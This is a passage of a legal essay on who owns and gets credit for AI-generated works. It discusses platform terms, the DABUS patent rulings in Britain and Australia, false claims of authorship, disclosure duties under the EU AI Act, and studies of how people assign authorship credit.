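Replacing ownership with control would avoid this gap. The media company would then own its articles without negotiating for them, although it might be hard to say who controls a system that runs on one company's servers and follows another person's prompts. Matulionyte and Lee rely on contract and competition instead. The media company can pay a higher fee to own the articles, and if the IT company refuses, it can go to another vendor. They expect that threat to push system owners towards acceptable terms.

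### Contracting out of the rule

A default rule saves costs when it gives most people what they would have agreed on anyway. OpenAI's contracts suggest that the AI-owner rule would not do this. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the user owns the output as between the user and OpenAI, and OpenAI assigns the user all its rights in the output, "if any". Its *Business terms* make the same assignment to companies. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such contracts, Cerebras offers access to other developers' models, claims no ownership of the output, and leaves ownership to each model's terms. In *OpenAI Assigns Output Ownership to User*, ConductAtlas counts clauses of this type on 250 of 343 platforms, but this broad category includes promises about customers' own data.

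If these terms are typical, most commercial users would contract out of the AI-owner rule. That takes little effort when one sentence in a standard contract covers millions of people, but a rule in favour of users would make that sentence unnecessary. OpenAI's clause also has much the same effect under every rule in the table, because users keep any rights the law gives them and receive any it gives OpenAI. The default therefore matters mostly where there is no contract or the contract does not mention output.

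The same terms weaken the argument about access. OpenAI lets the public use its models without claiming ownership of the output, and earns its money from subscriptions and fees, much as the Beijing court assumed a developer would. IBM may have needed more encouragement in its day, but developers do not seem to need ownership of the output to give the public access.

The user may not get much from the assignment. Where AI-generated works have no copyright, OpenAI has nothing to assign, and the assignment does not stop a stranger from copying the output. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, which the assignment does not cover. For some businesses, liability may matter more than ownership. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) indemnify customers who build on its models against claims that their output infringes someone else's rights, with some exceptions.

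Users who cannot negotiate are in a weaker position than the media company. Matulionyte and Lee concede that an ordinary Magenta user has to accept the standard terms, especially if the service is free. Such users can get good terms without bargaining, as OpenAI's users do, but competition only helps them before they have made the work. A musician who learns after a month that Google owns the song can switch to another system but cannot take the song. Few people read the terms beforehand, and the company that writes them knows the law much better than they do. If users owned the output by default, a company that wanted to keep it would have to say so in the contract, whereas under the AI-owner rule it could keep the output without mentioning ownership.

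The rule also creates work for anyone who later buys the song. A record label would have to find out which system the musician used and what its terms were at the time. The rule therefore provides less certainty than Matulionyte and Lee claim, since identifying the AI's owner is only the first step.

### Licensed models and public weights

Establishing who owns an AI system can itself be difficult, and Matulionyte and Lee leave such disputes outside their article. They note that software companies usually license their programs rather than sell them outright, and that the developer usually remains the owner even when one customer has an exclusive licence. The AI-owner rule would therefore mostly give copyright in the output to developers, a result that Matulionyte and Lee found hard to justify when they discussed *Nova* and *Tencent*. They now justify it by investment instead of creative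 contribution, but the result for the media company is the same.

The AI-owner rule is even harder to apply to models with public weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer, if it is powerful enough. The "owner" could be the company that trained the model or the person who has the copy. If it is the company, it could hold rights in millions of works that it has never seen, unless its licence gives them up. If it is the person with the copy, the rule would in effect give copyright to users. Google released Magenta's code as open source, so the song in the article's example could belong to Google or to the person with the copy. People also retrain public models on their own material, and the result might have two owners with no working relationship, which brings back the problem of co-ownership.

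The weights may not have an owner. A program computes them automatically during training, so an Australian court that followed *Telstra* might find no copyright in them. A company can still control secret weights through the law of confidence, but it loses most of that protection when it publishes them. For some public models, the rule might therefore identify no owner, and the output would also be unowned.

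### The later DABUS rulings

The article came out in February 2022, five months after the Court of Appeal dismissed Thaler's next appeal. Matulionyte and Lee noted in a footnote that the court had not specifically addressed whether Thaler could be both inventor and owner. But the majority did decide that owning DABUS gave him no right to the patents. His lawyers had relied on accession, an old doctrine under which, for example, the owner of a cow owns its calf. Lord Justice Arnold held that it applies only to physical things. Unlike a calf, an idea can be used by any number of people at once, so possessing the machine does not give anyone exclusive possession of the idea.

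Arnold took one of his examples from copyright. If one person takes a digital photograph with another's camera, the photographer may own the copyright, but the camera's owner does not. He added that under the Copyright Act 1956 the copyright had belonged to the owner of the film. British law therefore once had a rule for photographs quite close to an AI-owner rule, which Parliament abandoned in the 1988 Act. This is some evidence against adopting an AI-owner rule, though with a camera there is normally a photographer who can own the copyright instead, and with an automated system there may be nobody comparable.

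An Australian judge accepted a similar property argument in 2021, as Clayton Utz explained in *Robots are taking over the patent world*, but the Federal Court of Australia set aside his orders in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022).

In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the ownership argument too, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. Lord Kitchin, who had decided *Nova* as a trial judge, wrote that DABUS was not a person and so could not be an inventor, which left Thaler with no inventor through whom to claim. Kitchin also saw "no principled basis" for applying accession to concepts for new devices, because the doctrine concerns tangible property. He stressed that the court was interpreting the Patents Act 1977, not deciding whether the law ought to protect what machines produce.

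He added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool. Thaler later made that claim, but the High Court held in September 2025 that he could not change his account, as IPKat reported in *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025). NIPC Law's *The End of DABUS?* (2025) covers a further ruling that November on permission to appeal.

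The objection about tangible property also applies to copyright, since songs, like inventions, are intangible. The lack of a human inventor matters less for copyright, at least in Britain, because section 9(3) supplies an author by legal fiction. The AI-owner rule therefore cannot rest on existing property law, and a legislature would probably have to enact it. The Supreme Court did not consider whether the rule would be a good idea.

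Matulionyte (2025), in *'AI is not an Inventor'*, a note in the *Modern Law Review*, accepts that insisting on human inventors might discourage people from developing and using AI that invents on its own. But she argues that the requirement will help keep people actively involved in inventing and foster human ingenuity. This position is closer to the 2020 submission than to the article with Lee, which assumed that protection was desirable. She also expects the judgment to make it harder to extend patent law to non-human inventors.

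Matulionyte thinks the decision exposed gaps that need new legal solutions, especially on who owns AI-assisted inventions and how to check claims of inventorship. The second gap is clear from the judgment. The patent office does not investigate whether a plausible statement about the inventor is correct, so an applicant who relied heavily on an AI system could name themselves as the inventor and probably never have to explain what the system did.

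## Who should be credited and what should be disclosed

Who gets credit for a work is a separate question from who owns its copyright, and some artists who use AI would like to credit the AI. The music company Uncanny Valley, for example, won the AI Song Contest in 2020 with a song made using AI. It wanted to list the AI as a contributor, but found that copyright law would not recognize the AI as an author. Matulionyte used this example in her September 2021 post, two months after an Australian judge ruled that the AI system DABUS could be an inventor. She asked whether courts might also treat AI as an author, with the copyright going to the AI's owner.

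She saw two arguments for this. First, if no person made a creative contribution to a work, it might be unfair to list a person as its author and fairer to credit the actual creator, human or not. Second, human creators would lose little, because people would still own the works, earn the rewards and be responsible for bringing them to the public.

The argument from fairness is a little odd, since neither credit nor its absence affects a program. The real complaint belongs to readers and listeners who take a human name at face value, but an artist can avoid misleading them by saying how the work was made, without calling the AI an author.

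Several of Matulionyte's objections concern how AI authorship would fit into existing law. Most copyright statutes fairly clearly mean a natural person by "author", and the term of copyright usually depends on when the author dies. Which human would own the work, and on what legal basis, is also unclear. She thought these questions would need legal reform. Legislators could deal with the term quite easily, as Britain did for computer-generated works. Ownership is harder, as she and Lee showed in an article the following year.

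Two other objections would remain after any such reform. Some commentators deny that AI creates anything independently and see it as a sophisticated tool, which deserves no more credit than earlier tools did. This view is plausible for a song that musicians developed with AI, but less helpful for a picture made from one short prompt, because calling the AI a tool does not make the person who typed the prompt an author.

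The last objection is ethical. Naming an AI as an author could be a step towards giving it rights and a legal status, which Matulionyte thought might be premature and even dangerous. Crediting an AI as the author is more likely to suggest that it is a person than crediting it as equipment would be. Films often credit the camera's manufacturer for equipment, and nobody takes this as a step towards rights for cameras.

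### The DABUS ruling on appeal

The Federal Court of Australia's ruling in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021) prompted the post. Justice Beach reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", and that such nouns can refer to things as well as people. He found nothing in the Patents Act that ruled out a machine inventor, and thought that refusing patents for want of a human inventor would work against the Act's stated aim of promoting innovation. He also quoted Ryan Abbott's example of someone who tells an AI to design a better phone battery. If the first person to recognize the value of the result counts as its inventor, the inventor could be an intern who happened to read the report.

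But Beach did not extend this reasoning to authors. He said that copyright law, unlike patent law, requires a human author and gives authors moral rights, which are personal rights that include attribution. So his ruling gave little support to AI authorship even before the appeal.

In April 2022 five judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed with Beach about inventors as well. The Patents Act allows a patent only for the inventor or for someone who claims through the inventor, for example by assignment. Beach had read these as separate routes, so that Thaler could claim through a machine that could not itself hold a patent. The appeal judges held that every route starts with a natural person, and pointed out that something without a legal identity cannot assign anything. They also thought Beach had let his policy preferences guide his reading of the statute. They considered the policy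 questions urgent but did not think the court could answer them by interpreting the present Act.

They also noted that nobody had explored whether the application had a human inventor. The parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, but who counts as an inventor is a question of law. This point could matter for authors too.

This gap counted against Thaler when he sought permission to appeal to the High Court. *AI generated inventions remain unpatentable in Australia for now* (2022), by Allens, the law firm that acted for him, explains that the judges worried they would be unable to examine whether he was himself the inventor. They refused permission in November 2022. Justice Gordon, who had decided the *Telstra* directories case at first instance, said his case was "not the appropriate vehicle" for the question. Dunlop's *High Court denies special leave in AI inventorship case*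 points out that the High Court may therefore still take up the question in another case.

Like Thaler's, an artist's own account of who made a work does not settle who its author is. If Uncanny Valley's musicians put independent intellectual effort into the song, they could be its authors under Australian law even if they credited the AI. But an opponent in an infringement case might use that credit as evidence that they contributed little.

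### False claims of authorship

By 2023 the public had easy access to image generators and chatbots, and the question of what happens when people don't disclose AI's role had become more pressing. Matulionyte took up this question in her May 2023 post. Boris Eldagsen disclosed that AI had generated his prize-winning image only after his win was announced. If he had kept quiet, the public would have continued to believe that it was a photograph.

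Copyright law would not have required him to credit the AI. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors a right to claim authorship of their works, but an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot hold that right. It is less clear whether a person may put their own name on AI output, because that depends on whether they contributed enough to be the author. Matulionyte suggests that people who did not might still claim authorship because they want copyright, expect a work with a human author to sell better, or want others to think they made it without much help from technology.

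Australia has a rule against false attribution, which gives authors a right not to have their works credited to someone else. If a man publishes a friend's drawing under his own name, the friend is the author and can sue. If he signs a picture that an image generator made from one short prompt, there is probably no author and so nobody who can sue him, even though he contributed very little. The British version would not help either, because it gives the right to the person wrongly named as the author, and here that person chose to be named.

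Matulionyte then turns to section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, which prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct. Claiming human authorship of a work that AI fully or largely generated is arguably misleading, especially to buyers who care whether a person made it. Relying on the Consumer Law avoids the problem of who can sue, because competitors, customers and the regulator can all seek an injunction under it without being authors.

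However, section 18 applies only to conduct "in trade or commerce". It would cover a business that sells AI prints as its owner's paintings, but not a teenager who posts the same pictures to impress friends. Whether it covers a competition entry could depend on the entrant's purpose, since a professional photographer may enter to promote a business and an amateur just for fun.

Even in a sale, a court would have to decide what buyers understand by the name on a work. The label "painted by hand" is false if a machine made the picture. A name on the cover of a novel is more ambiguous, because readers know that celebrities often put their names on ghostwritten books. Section 18 is therefore better suited to explicit lies about how someone made a work than to failures to disclose the use of AI.

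### When to disclose the use of AI

A duty to disclose would directly address silence about the use of AI. By 2023, the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI and Australia's AI ethics principles both called for people to know when they are dealing with AI. Matulionyte objected that these were unenforceable and that it was unclear how far they applied to art.

Matulionyte suggested that disclosure should depend on how much the AI contributed. Requiring public disclosure might be reasonable when AI generated all or most of a work, but is perhaps unnecessary when a musician used AI only for mastering, the final adjustment of a recording's sound. She noted that artists may use many AI tools on one work, which complicates transparency, and she wanted a broader public discussion before any disclosure became mandatory.

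The examples are sensible, but they don't cover the many cases in between. A novelist might write every sentence of a book whose plot came from a chatbot. The novelist would have copyright in the text, but some readers would probably still want to know where the plot came from. Cooper's point about honesty applies when AI made nearly everything, since someone who admits this may lose the copyright.

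The EU has since gone beyond guidelines. Article 50 of the AI Act has imposed several duties since 2 August 2026, as Kovalchuk (2026) describes in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must ensure people know when they are interacting with AI and must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

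According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that material in circulation before August does not need marking. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's position on the musician matches Matulionyte's. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, which would probably include most mastering tools. It also leaves out people who use AI for purely personal purposes, much as section 18 does.

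The two approaches differ more on works that AI largely generated. Under the Act, a deepfake is a convincing fake that resembles existing people, objects, places or events. Whether this covers a portrait of women who never existed, like Eldagsen's, is debatable. If it does, a lighter rule for evidently artistic works lets their makers disclose the use of AI in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. The Act requires disclosure for AI-generated text only when someone publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest, so a publisher could sell an AI-written romance without telling readers. Even a news article needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, an exemption that Usercentrics' *EU AI Act* also describes.

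The EU rules mainly protect people from false beliefs about the world, whereas Matulionyte was also concerned with false beliefs about who made a work. A realistic AI video of a flood in Sydney would need disclosure in Europe even if an artist had spent weeks on it. The romance would carry at most a hidden mark from the company that supplied the AI, so the Act would be little help to someone who wants to know whether a person wrote the book.

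### How people judge credit

Matulionyte later helped study how people think about these questions. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?* (2024, in print 2025), Formosa, Bankins, Matulionyte and Ghasemi asked 602 participants to consider a human author who had help writing a short novel. The scenarios varied the amount of help (low, medium or high) and whether it came from a person or an AI. Each amount could come from either source, so the researchers could separate the effects of amount and source.

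The amount of help a person received with a novel affected how far participants regarded that person as its author and creator, and how responsible they held that person for it. Whether the help came from a human or an AI made no difference to these judgments. But participants thought a human helper deserved more credit as author and creator, and bore more responsibility, than an AI that had given the same level of help.

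People give a novelist the same credit whether an editor or ChatGPT rewrites half of the novel, but they give ChatGPT less credit than the editor. They therefore do not seem to divide a fixed amount of credit between novelist and helper, since the total is smaller when the helper is an AI.

One plausible explanation is that participants judged the novelist by how much the novelist had done, regardless of who did the rest. To judge the helper, they would also have had to consider whether it could deserve credit or take blame. ChatGPT, unlike an editor, cannot answer for a libellous chapter. If so, most people are closer to seeing AI as a tool than to believing that fairness requires naming it as an author.

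Participants also thought it more important to disclose help from a person than help from an AI. They may have been considering the editor's interests as well as the reader's, since an editor whose work stays secret loses recognition and perhaps future jobs. Or they may have regarded AI as ordinary software, like a spelling checker. Either way, the result fits poorly with rules that require disclosure of AI but not of ghostwriters. It doesn't count against all such rules, because participants may have wanted to know about both kinds of help, and a result about a short novel may not apply to a fake video of a politician.

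Attitudes could also shift as people get used to AI, but so far they seem fairly stable. The University of Queensland's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study in which Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen compared an international survey from 2017/2018 with a new round in 2024/2025. They found only minor change, and people still saw authorship as human.

Participants' views on credit don't settle who is an author in law. They could give someone a little credit or a lot, but a court has to decide whether that person is an author, and it looks for independent intellectual effort in the expression. A friend who suggests a brilliant plot twist may deserve much credit without becoming a joint author. A ghostwriter is normally the author in law, however much credit readers give the celebrity. Popular opinion matters more under section 18, since courts ask how ordinary members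 of the audience would understand what a seller said. If most buyers came to assume that novelists use chatbots, a name on a cover would be less likely to mislead them.

### Authors whose works train AI

Rules on credit and labels do little for authors whose works were used to train an AI, and much of Matulionyte's recent writing is about these authors. She had already discussed training in 2020, and none of her posts listed by Wolters Kluwer after May 2023 is about authorship. In *Reconceptualizing the Reproduction Right in the age of AI*, Matulionyte (2025) argues that training a model on a work should count as copying it, even if the model stores no copy in the usual sense, because training embeds the work's content in the model's parameters for later use. She points out that authors' rights have expanded with earlier technologies, and that if the law took this view, authors could license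 training and act against models trained abroad but offered in their own country. These points support changing the law more than they support the claim that a model already contains copies, since authors' need for payment does not show that anyone has copied their work. According to Macquarie University, a related article on data transparency and copyright, with Formosa, Strowel and Montefiore, came out in August 2026.
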